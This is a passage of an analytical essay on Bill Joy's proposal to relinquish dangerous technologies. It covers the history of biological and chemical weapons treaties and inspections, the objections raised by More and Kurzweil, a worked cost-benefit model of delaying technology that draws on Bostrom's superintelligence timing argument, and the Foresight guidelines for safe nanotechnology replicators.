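The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it. In the early 1980s it built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, to produce anthrax bombs. The plant never made a stockpile, according to its former director, but it was meant to start production at short notice. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed nearly 70 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for more than a decade outsiders could not settle the matter because they had no right to inspect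 the site. In 1998 a Russian general admitted that work at a test site in the 1970s and 1980s had violated the treaty.

Former Soviet officials said they had believed that the American renunciation was a hoax to cover a secret programme. They had reason to make excuses for breaking a treaty, and the Soviet Union might have cheated anyway. But if they were telling the truth, the lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had destroyed its weapons but could not prove it to the rival it most needed to convince. After the Cold War, the United States, Russia and Britain agreed in principle to visit one another's military laboratories, but by 1999 the talks had broken down.

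Joy's essay does not mention the Soviet programme, although the talk he cites in his footnote describes it at length. This omission is serious because the Soviet Union, one of the three states responsible for looking after the treaty, ran a large secret programme for years under the kind of agreement that Joy presented as a reason for hope.

Biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and the independent observer Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because countries hardly ever used such weapons before the 1972 treaty. The only use in war that Meselson could name was by the Japanese army in Manchuria. He thought people had long felt a special revulsion against fighting with disease, which the treaty turned into law. People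 feel no comparable revulsion against robots or carbon nanotubes.

Meselson also disagreed with Joy about the main danger. He accepted that biotechnology could give many people the means of mass destruction, but he thought that whether it became a weapon would depend more on what the leading states did than on "lone misanthropes", cults or rogue governments. Inspection suits this danger better than the one Joy described, because a state has known laboratories and a reputation to lose.

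### Why inspection worked better for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. By Meselson's count, about 200 inspectors made some 350 visits in its first two and a half years. They went to 34 storage sites, which held around eight million chemical munitions awaiting destruction, and to some ordinary factories. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last remaining chemical weapons declared by any member.

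So inspectors can check a commercial industry for forbidden weapons. In a speech printed in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American diplomat Donald Mahley explained why this was easier with chemicals. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, because making them everywhere would not be profitable. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need equipment that an inspector can recognise. Governments can therefore list these plants, and any that is not listed is suspicious for that reason alone.

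Even this system has failed against a determined government. Inspectors are much better at counting what a state declares than at finding what it hides. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but the treaty organisation's investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

### The collapse of the biological protocol

Mahley gave his speech in Geneva on 25 July 2001, fifteen months after Joy's essay appeared, to explain why the United States was rejecting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators had worked on the 218-page text for six and a half years. Mahley's argument was close to Joy's rule, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

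Almost any reasonably sized biological facility could do weapons work, Mahley said, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, which kept opening, closing and moving. Members would declare an almost random selection of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to be making weapons, because most of the laboratories were there. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

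At the pace of the chemical inspections, 140 visits a year, inspectors would need about seventy years to see 10,000 American facilities once. A much larger staff could go faster, but Mahley said no one in the talks was willing to consider an organisation of the necessary size and skill.

He was just as sceptical about protecting commercial secrets. A competitor can infer from a plant's capacity how large a market the company expects, and from the arrangement of its equipment how it keeps its costs down. The draft let companies shield such information from inspectors, but he thought the safeguards were too weak and that companies which used them would attract suspicion. Joy had hoped that new legal protection would make transparency acceptable, but here the country with some of the most valuable secrets rejected the protection on offer. Some other delegations wanted to drop it, arguing that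 only a few advanced countries needed it.

Most governments at the talks disagreed with Mahley. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than fifty of the roughly fifty-five negotiating states had supported the draft as the basis for an agreement. Meselson had already argued that even imperfect inspection keeps honest states compliant when they are tempted to test the limits, deters would-be cheats who fear being found out, and makes exposed violations harder for other governments to ignore. A treaty can have these effects even if its inspectors miss many violations.

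The United States had a further reason to object, because it described the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and so had the most to lose from visits to military laboratories. Its refusal was therefore not based only on whether inspection could work. The talks might have failed even without that refusal, because some countries wanted to end existing export controls as part of the deal. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the Bush administration later proposed nine voluntary measures instead, most of which governments would carry out through national laws.

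The numbers matter more to Joy's scheme than the politics. Mahley was talking about weapons that almost every government had already agreed to ban, whereas Joy wanted to check commercial research in three fields. His inspectors would have had to tell dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, which is harder than telling a weapons factory from a civilian one.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not formally discuss verification for about twenty years after 2001. They set up a working group in 2022. *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), described the group's talks as a chance to make progress again.

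In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and not dwell on the details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* was more reserved, arguing that AI could help members collect and compare information but could not create a verification system they had not agreed to. Software might well help inspectors cope with the number of laboratories, but it would not give them the right to enter one.

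The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) made a more modest proposal, for another group to develop measures such as compulsory declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. These measures were not to harm national security, economic development or intellectual property, so the conflict that Joy noticed in 2000 and Mahley described in 2001 remained. The new group would report to a conference due in 2032, sixty years after the convention. The treaty's secretariat has three permanent posts and one temporary one, and the draft would raise the number to seven.

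Even this modest plan has been hard to agree on. At a session in February 2026, governments disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In August the United States was among those questioning the words "legally-binding". On the last day of that session, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the new group would discuss. By then they had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft, though none of it counts until they agree on the whole.

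NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identified another dispute, over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The group's final session is due to run for five days in Geneva from 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the conference that created the group, has warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

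The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department's annual review had raised concerns about research in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The convention provides no routine way to check whether these concerns are right.

### The plan of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan that Oppenheimer helped write in 1946, rejected letting countries run their own nuclear industries under inspection. Inspectors would then have had to work out what each government intended. The report instead proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, leaving only safer work to individual countries. Mining uranium would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found a government doing it would not need to determine its intent.

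In terms of Joy's rule, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have made verification easier by forbidding much more. This was conceivable in 1946 because uranium was scarce and there was no civilian nuclear power industry to take over. The equivalent for genetics would be an international agency that owned every laboratory able to engineer a dangerous microbe. In 2000 that would have meant taking over much of a profitable industry and a large part of medical research.

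The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the United Nations, added swift punishment for violators and wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing that punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before they discussed controls, while the Americans wanted the controls first. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan, but also that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it without them. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the authority would have worked. It shows that a sensible scheme can fail because the parties disagree about who should go first, a problem Joy did not raise about his own scheme.

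### What an oath could add

Joy proposed the scientists' oath for a practical purpose. If a vaccine laboratory differs from a weapons laboratory in what the work is for, the people who work there are the most likely to know which it is. An oath would oblige them to refuse forbidden work, and whistle-blowers would tell inspectors what they knew.

He traced the idea to Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and one of the most senior physicists on the Manhattan Project. In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and later helped found the Pugwash conferences on arms control. He took up Bethe's call that December in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, where he proposed a voluntary Hippocratic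 oath for scientists and argued that whistle-blowing should become part of their ethos. The American student branch of Pugwash had a pledge for young scientists, who promised not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment.

Joy wanted to apply this tradition to work that it did not fit very well. Bethe was asking scientists not to make weapons, and people generally know when they are making one. The student pledge rules out work intended to do harm, but Joy feared accidents and the slow accumulation of useful discoveries as much as malice. A biologist looking for a cure could keep the pledge and still publish the knowledge that Joy wanted scientists to forgo. Joy's oath would have needed a list of forbidden subjects, which he did not provide.

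There is little direct evidence on whether such oaths change what scientists do. In experiments, people who promise to be honest just before a task in which they could cheat for money tend to cheat somewhat less. But they made the promise only minutes earlier and stand to lose only a small sum, whereas a scientist might have to give up a career to keep a promise made at graduation.

An oath is weakest when people think that breaking it will protect their country. Soviet medical graduates swore an oath, yet Kanatzhan Alibekov, an army doctor, ran the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. Like many scientists in such programmes, he believed that the other side was doing the same. Rotblat's example is not much more encouraging for Joy, since the Manhattan Project continued after he left.

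Whistle-blowing has a better record. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Alibekov left for the United States in 1992. Together they revealed what no inspector had been in a position to find. But Pasechnik came forward fourteen years after the convention took effect, and both men had to leave their country to speak freely. Whistle-blowers can help expose a large programme that lasts for decades, but they are much less likely to stop a small group that needs only a few months.

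Governments still support codes of conduct, provided that they are voluntary. The draft of October 2025 encouraged voluntary codes and welcomed the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which are named after the Chinese city. By August 2026, CBW Events reported, delegates disagreed over how the text should refer to the guidelines. The United States wanted to delete the reference, Iran preferred to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

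Meselson described a stronger way to make individuals responsible. The convention binds states, which are supposed to punish offenders at home. Some lawyers and scientists were then discussing a further treaty under which anyone who ordered or knowingly helped with biological or chemical weapons could be prosecuted or extradited in any country that had joined, whatever office they held. The threat of prison might deter the colleagues and officials whose help a larger programme needs, though probably not a man like the biologist in *The White Plague*, who has nothing left to lose.

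## Would relinquishment fail or do harm, as Kurzweil and More replied?

In his May 2000 essay for the Extropy Institute, More argued against Joy that relinquishment could not work, because too many people had reasons to refuse or cheat, and that it was unethical, because it would prolong suffering that technology could end. He also mentioned the objection that enforcement would lead to authoritarian control, but left it for a separate response. Kurzweil's reply that October was friendlier and addressed many of the same points.

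### Getting six billion people to agree

Joy wrote that the future would be much less dangerous if people could agree, "as a species", on what they wanted. Max More thought this was a fantasy. He argued that many of the six billion people then alive badly needed the medical and material benefits of the new technologies, and that they would not read the Dalai Lama, as Joy recommended, and go along with Joy's plan. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so More asked how they could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from developing the new technologies.

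Joy needed the consent of only the few people who could do the research, not of all six billion. Hardly anyone was trying to build an assembler in 2000, and an agreement among a handful of governments would have covered nearly all the places where anyone might soon succeed. This answer does not work for genetics, where thousands of laboratories were already at work.

The nuclear example is also less damaging to Joy's case than More supposed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2000 there were only eight, counting Israel. Slow spread helps only if a few owners are much less dangerous than many, however. Limiting replicators to eight owners would not be enough if one careless owner could destroy the biosphere.

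More thought nobody could prevent machine intelligence, so he recommended what business strategists called "embrace and extend". Dominant companies had once tried to suppress disruptive inventions, whereas Cisco and Microsoft absorbed them. More wanted people to do the same by connecting themselves to computers and sensors, so that the machines would become part of them instead of their rivals. His proposal assumes that people can absorb machines as fast as the machines improve. Joy also doubted that anyone who had merged with a machine would still be human.

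### Work that goes underground

Kurzweil predicted that giving up broad fields of technology would drive them underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation. He expected that terrorists and other irresponsible people would then be the only ones with deadly expertise.

Joy could answer that research is harder to do in secret. Staff at a secret laboratory cannot publish, advertise for specialists or order unusual equipment without attracting attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because the cult used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, which German chemists had discovered in 1938. Small groups mostly use what others have already discovered, so they would have less to work with if fewer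 discoveries were made openly.

Governments are much better than terrorists at secret research because they can hide and pay thousands of scientists for decades, as the Soviet programme showed. Kurzweil's objection therefore applies more strongly to hostile states than to the terrorists he used as his example.

He and More also worried that if responsible scientists stopped work, they might not know how to recognise or counter an attack. More wanted open societies to speed up instead: to do more research on defences against nanotechnology, develop faster ways to decode and disable engineered germs, and think more about how to limit runaway AI. In an article excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil wrote that pursuing relinquishment would "only distract us" from this work, and added, "This is a race".

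Research on defence can also help attackers. Faster sequencing of unknown germs mainly helps doctors, but anyone who builds a dangerous replicator to practise fighting it has created the thing they fear. More and Kurzweil were right that some research makes people safer, but that does not justify speeding up all of it.

### The last hundredth of one percent

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* accepted that a ban on molecular nanotechnology could in theory avoid the risks if it were 100 percent effective, but argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Adding nanotechnology to existing weapons treaties might therefore only put the United States and other rule-following countries at a disadvantage.

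More called partial relinquishment unilateral disarmament. He wrote that it would disarm responsible people and leave powerful technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He hoped Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of the new technologies, a reference to the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

The drafters did not explain what the 0.01 percent was a share of. If they meant one laboratory in 10,000, they were assuming that it could do alone what all 10,000 would otherwise have done together. Drexler had compared building an assembler to the moon landing, and a single outlaw laboratory would probably take far longer to build one, if it succeeded at all. A ban could therefore delay the technology by decades even if a few laboratories cheated. The delay would be much shorter once the hard work was done and cheats only had to copy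 it.

The same argument applies to the drafters' own voluntary rules, because if 99.99 percent of developers follow them, the rest can still build a replicator that survives outdoors. Max More admitted that less cautious developers would refuse even limited restrictions, but he answered that the law-abiding majority would also have the technology and could defend themselves with it. The 99.99 percent argument therefore depends on whether defence works, and Joy denied that it does.

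Joy could also reply that he wanted an international agreement with inspections, not for one country to disarm alone. His favourite example, the American renunciation of biological weapons, does not support this reply, because it was unilateral and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A country cannot deter an attacker it cannot identify, but having its own replicators would not solve that problem either. If open societies accelerate, as More proposed, their rivals have a reason to accelerate too, and Joy thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk of all.

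The Foresight Institute drafters were less certain than More. They saw "reasonable arguments on both sides" of the treaty question, but as a group they did not endorse a treaty. Like Meselson, they suggested that moral repugnance may have held back biological weapons, which would mean that a rule can do some good even when people can break it.

### Economic suicide

Kurzweil described the new technologies as "roads paved with gold". He argued that relinquishing technological advancement in a competitive world would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

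This may be true of a country that stops alone. If its competitors stop too, they all lose the benefits of the technology, but none falls behind the others. Competition is therefore a reason to make an agreement binding. Joy had also said that companies would not stop voluntarily.

Governments have sometimes made restraint economically worthwhile. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The Foresight guidelines similarly proposed that, where possible, nanotechnology developers who refused to follow responsible rules should have less access to patents, technology and markets. But chemical companies could replace the banned chemicals with others, while medicine had no obvious substitute for genetics.

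Kurzweil was also talking about technological advancement in general. Giving up one field, or part of one, would cost much less. Opponents of engineered crops created legal, political and regulatory obstacles to them in Europe, and the continent did not become poor. Going ahead can also be expensive, as it was for the maker of StarLink maize. Brown and Duguid added that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because others had. Governments may compete out of envy even when the economic case is poor, so Kurzweil's "economic imperative" is less rational than it sounds, but it is just as hard to resist.

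### Good and bad uses in the same laboratory

Kurzweil argued that nobody can separate the benefits of technology from its dangers, and quoted Theodore Kaczynski in support, naming him only after the quotation. Kaczynski had argued that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply. Unlike Kaczynski, Kurzweil thought that the benefits outweighed the harm. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it was the result of engineers making things smaller in every branch of technology.

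Joy could agree that useful and dangerous work are entangled across a whole field and still argue that some products can be given up separately. Chemists who make pesticides and chemists who make nerve gas share much of their knowledge, but governments banned nerve gas without closing the chemical industry. Kurzweil himself wanted engineers to give up certain designs, including devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. His proposal works only if people can tell those designs from the rest.

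More and Kurzweil both took Joy to be attacking whole fields, but in places he was more careful. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", and he thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if people developed it with care. Yet he also wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, which is harder to sort into good and bad than finished products are. Learning why one strain of influenza spreads faster than another, for example, is useful for making both vaccines and weapons. The entanglement objection is therefore strong against limiting knowledge, but much weaker against relinquishing particular technologies.

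### Who would watch the laboratories?

More did not argue for his claim about authoritarian control in the May essay, but he gave historical examples of what he meant. People who wanted to limit knowledge had burned books, forbidden others to read dangerous ideas and put science under state control. He wrote that adding coercion to relinquishment would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

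Kurzweil was in a weaker position to make this objection, because his own programme included regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in a large share of telephone calls. He also mentioned the disputes over Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring e-mail, and over giving the authorities a "trap door" into encrypted messages. In their debate, Kurzweil and Dertouzos both rejected relinquishment and accepted computer-assisted surveillance. Joy could reply that the police will need to watch more people if dangerous tools are common.

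Joy could also point to the controls that democracies already place on dangerous technologies. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* makes this point about rules that democratic countries agree on collectively. The reviewer doubted that Kurzweil would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to secret government programmes. In October 2005, Kurzweil himself joined Joy in arguing in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Joy's inspections would have gone further than most such controls because they would have reached into private computers. Courts and elected legislatures could limit the inspectors' powers, but Joy did not propose any such limits.

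In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same dilemma for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Tight enforcement could lead towards a totalitarian system and make the ban permanent, since the work could not continue anywhere. Loose enforcement would let the work continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative countries. Whether there is a tolerable level in between depends on the size of the forbidden project. Ordinary inspectors might well notice an effort comparable to the moon landing, but stopping something that a graduate student can do at home would require watching nearly everyone.

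### Pascal's wager and serial extinction

More's ethical argument begins with the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who held that people who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does. They give up little by believing and may gain eternal happiness, while disbelief risks eternal damnation. According to More, Joy was making a similar bet, reasoning that extinction would be so terrible that any effective way of making it less likely must be right if it requires little sacrifice.

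More accepted this reasoning as far as it went, but complained that Joy "loads the dice" by assuming that relinquishment would work and have few drawbacks. He put the chance of worldwide success at practically zero. He thought partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely, and that relinquishment would mean, among other things, continued illness and death for billions of people.

The comparison with Pascal is only partly fair. An infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is, so evidence hardly matters to Pascal's wager. The deaths of six billion people would be a finite loss, and the 30 percent risk that Joy cited is not tiny. Evidence about the risk, or about the chance of reducing it, should therefore change the answer. The comparison fits Joy better where he asks for great caution even if extinction is merely possible.

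One standard objection to Pascal's wager also applies to Joy's argument for relinquishment. A god might instead punish believers, in which case Pascal's reasoning would support disbelief. Likewise, if More was right that partial relinquishment would increase the danger, fear of extinction would be a reason to reject partial relinquishment.

More wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He predicted that future generations would be horrified that crowds had protested against engineered crops but never demonstrated for faster research on ageing. The phrase "serial extinction" blurs an important difference, because when people die one at a time, others are born and carry on, while extinction also prevents all future lives. But people who care only about those alive today have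 much less reason to make that distinction.

More considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. Yet the medical benefits Kurzweil could already point to, including human insulin and better AIDS treatments, came from biotechnology. On More's ranking, the world could have given up assemblers without losing any existing treatment. The main loss would have been cures that nanotechnology might one day produce, and nobody knew how likely those were.

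More acknowledged that he and Joy probably disagreed about values as well as facts. He thought Joy put safety, stability and caution first, while he himself valued challenge, the relief of suffering and the drive to go beyond human limits. Joy had quoted Friedrich Nietzsche's remark about the danger of "truth at any price" as a warning, and More replied that Nietzsche liked the danger. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice, so proof that inspections worked would not have been enough to persuade him.

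Joy's best answer is that extinction would also end the search for knowledge and everything else More valued. People may risk their own lives for something they value more than safety, as mountaineers do, but that doesn't entitle them to risk everyone else's. More hoped to reduce the danger by using technology to "debug human nature", starting with a better understanding of emotions, but the people Joy feared most would probably be the least willing to volunteer for such changes.

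### What would a year's delay cost?

Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the technology. Neither he nor More compared the number of patients with the number of people human extinction would kill. The illustrative calculation below uses present-day figures to show which assumptions matter.

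About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, mentions a figure of about 100,000 deaths from ageing a day, or 36 million a year. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes, including ageing, at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a new technology would prevent all of these deaths and relinquishment delays it by one year. Between 36 and 62 million people would then die because of the delay. If the delay also lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 82 million lives on average. The lives saved equal the lives lost if the delay lowers the risk by 0.44 percentage points (36/8,200) for the lower death toll, or 0.76 points (62/8,200) for the higher one.

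The general formula for the break-even reduction in risk is:

*d = c × D / (w × (N + F))*

*D* is the number of deaths the technology could prevent in a year, *c* is the chance that the cures arrive, and *w* is the chance that relinquishment works. *N* is the number of people alive, and *F* is the number of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, multiplied by the weight one gives them. *d* is how much a year of successful relinquishment must lower the risk.

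| Assumptions | Break-even with 36 million deaths a year | Break-even with 62 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and relinquishment both certain, only living people count | 0.44 points | 0.76 points |
| Cures have a 50 percent chance | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| Relinquishment has a 10 percent chance | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Cures 50 percent, relinquishment 10 percent | 2.2 points | 3.8 points |
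| Both certain, future people count for ten times the living population | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |
| Relinquishment 10 percent, future people count for ten times the living population | 0.40 points | 0.69 points |

In the rows with a 10 percent chance of success, patients lose a year of progress even if relinquishment fails. This is the worst case for Joy, in which doctors obey the ban and attackers do not. If relinquishment fails because other laboratories carry on, those laboratories may also produce the cures, and fewer people would then die because of the delay. More's two claims therefore weaken each other a little, because a ban that stops nobody cannot cause billions of deaths.

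Leslie's estimate of a 30 percent risk over five centuries, spread evenly, comes to 0.06 percentage points a year. Even if relinquishment removed all of that risk, the harm a year's delay did to people now alive would outweigh the benefit, provided the cures were certain. The benefit would be greater than the harm if the cures had less than about a one in ten chance, or if future people counted for somewhat more than ten times the living population. But Joy feared that the danger would be concentrated in the coming decades, and if he was right, the yearly risk would be much higher.

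Bostrom made a similar calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but counted years of life instead of deaths. He assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence went well, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below 97 percent. Bostrom compared this to choosing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

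The 97 percent comes from assuming that success is certain to bring very long lives. If success brought them only one time in a hundred, and otherwise left people with their 40 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 25 percent.

He then asked how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. The model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate, 62 million deaths a year, is less than a third of that because most people die old. With the actual rate, the formula gives a wait until the risk is down to about 6 percent. But that rate is too low for a long wait, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they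 age.

Wood objects that superintelligence and death from old age are not the only options. He thinks that existing biotechnology, helped by today's AI, might defeat ageing without superintelligence. In the formula, *D* should include only the deaths that nothing else would prevent, which might be far fewer than 36 million. But Wood heads a longevity foundation and is raising money for this kind of research, and the foundation's first large experiment on mice, which combined four treatments, fell short of its target. Joy could not easily use Wood's answer either, because it relies on biotechnology, one of the fields that alarmed him.

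The largest disagreement is over future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that someone who counts all possible lives equally should care far more about avoiding extinction than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 calculations leave future people out, and he explained in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left them for future work, "which might never get done".

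Counting future people does not justify waiting forever, because other disasters could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compared the danger of launching advanced AI with the dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk. Joy set no end date for relinquishment, so he would have to show that it would keep preventing more danger than it prolonged.

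In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Either result of a majority vote would be hard on some people. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from haste, and that many of them cannot wait.

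## Can a technology be given up only in part?

In his October 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level" and described three levels. The first, which Theodore Kaczynski wanted, was to renounce all technology. The second, broad relinquishment, was to give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil preferred the third, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. It would give up only specific dangerous designs or capabilities while the rest of the field continued. He wrote that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress and both took its dangers seriously, and that if they disagreed, it was over "the granularity of relinquishment", or how much to give up.

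Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, described Joy as wanting to give up whole fields. This is a little unfair to Joy, and it hides a difference between them that is separate from how much each would give up. Kurzweil wanted to restrict what engineers build, while Joy also wanted to restrict what people learn. A ban on building a machine still lets anyone study how it would work and publish the results, whereas a ban on the knowledge forbids both, even on a narrow subject.

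A partial ban also needs a definition of what is forbidden, exact enough for engineers to check their designs against it. Kurzweil took his main example from the Foresight guidelines, the voluntary safety rules for molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* later adopted his label for the most important of these rules.

### The rules of June 2000

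Twelve people attended the workshop in Monterey where the guidelines began. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led most of the later revisions. The group modeled the guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. According to the Foresight Institute, privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review under those rules, and the NIH had relaxed the rules over time. The group was still debating whether its draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared.

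Version 3.7, the first public one, contains general principles, seven development principles and six design guidelines. The central rule reads: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It is the only one of the thirteen development and design rules that contains the word "must", while the others recommend or discourage.

The table lists the main rules and the failure each one guards against. The weaknesses in the last column do not come from the guidelines.

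| Rule | Failure it guards against | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| No replicator can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment | A machine escapes and multiplies outdoors | Somebody builds one on purpose |
| Machines depend on one artificial fuel, or on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature | An escaped machine finds all it needs outside | Somebody supplies the vitamin or designs a machine that does not need it |
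| Machines need broadcast instructions to copy themselves | A machine carries on when its operators want it to stop | Somebody adds a memory or takes over the transmitter |
| Designers encrypt any onboard blueprint so that a copying error scrambles it | Copies vary and begin to evolve | The change is in the machinery, not the blueprint |
| Control signals run through the whole device | Broken-off or salvaged parts keep working | An engineer rewires the parts |
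| Machines have termination dates | Machines outlast their job | The clock fails, or somebody resets it |
| Replicating systems keep audit trails | Nobody can tell who made a machine or where its copies went | Records help mainly after the event, and a saboteur will not keep them |
| Only developers who accept the guidelines get development tools | A careless or hostile person designs a dangerous machine | Somebody steals the tools or makes a false promise |
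| Insurers give discounts to developers who certify that they comply | Developers cut corners to save money | A developer has no insurance |

The word "vitamin" is borrowed from nutrition. The human body cannot make vitamin C, so sailors who went without fresh food for months got scurvy. A machine that needs a compound that only its maker stocks would likewise stop copying itself soon after it left its maker's site.

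The rule restricts development tools but not finished products that meet the guidelines. Anyone could buy a chair or a computer made by molecular nanotechnology, but only developers who had accepted the guidelines could get the equipment for designing new machines. This is consistent with fine-grained relinquishment, because the public would keep nearly all the benefits. But a developer might be able to design a weapon with the same tools used to design a chair, so the rule depends on somebody correctly judging which developers are responsible.

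### The broadcast architecture

Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture splits a replicator into a constructor, which builds things, and a computer, which holds the plans. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle wrote with Robert Freitas, describes a single central computer that sends one simple instruction at a time to a very large number of constructors, which carry it out. The signal could be as simple as pressure changes in the surrounding fluid. The constructor does not store the plans and needs almost none of the machinery for interpreting them, so it can be much simpler than the assembler Drexler described in 1986, which carried its plans on a tape. It can still build another constructor if the computer takes it through every step, but neither constructor can build anything once the signal stops.

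Freitas and Merkle gave two other reasons for the design. The part that has to copy itself becomes smaller and simpler, and operators can quickly switch it to a new product by changing the broadcast. These advantages give a developer who cares only about cost a reason to follow a voluntary rule calling for this design.

Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, while Freitas and Merkle wrote that living cells already use it. The two statements are compatible. The nucleus of a cell sends instructions copied from its DNA to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins but contain no plans. A ribosome cannot make another ribosome by itself, but the cell also contains the nucleus, so the whole cell can multiply wherever it finds food. A broadcast system is safe only if the transmitter does not travel with the machines it instructs, which is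 why Freitas and Merkle thought the safety was clearest when the computer sending the instructions was large and under direct human control.

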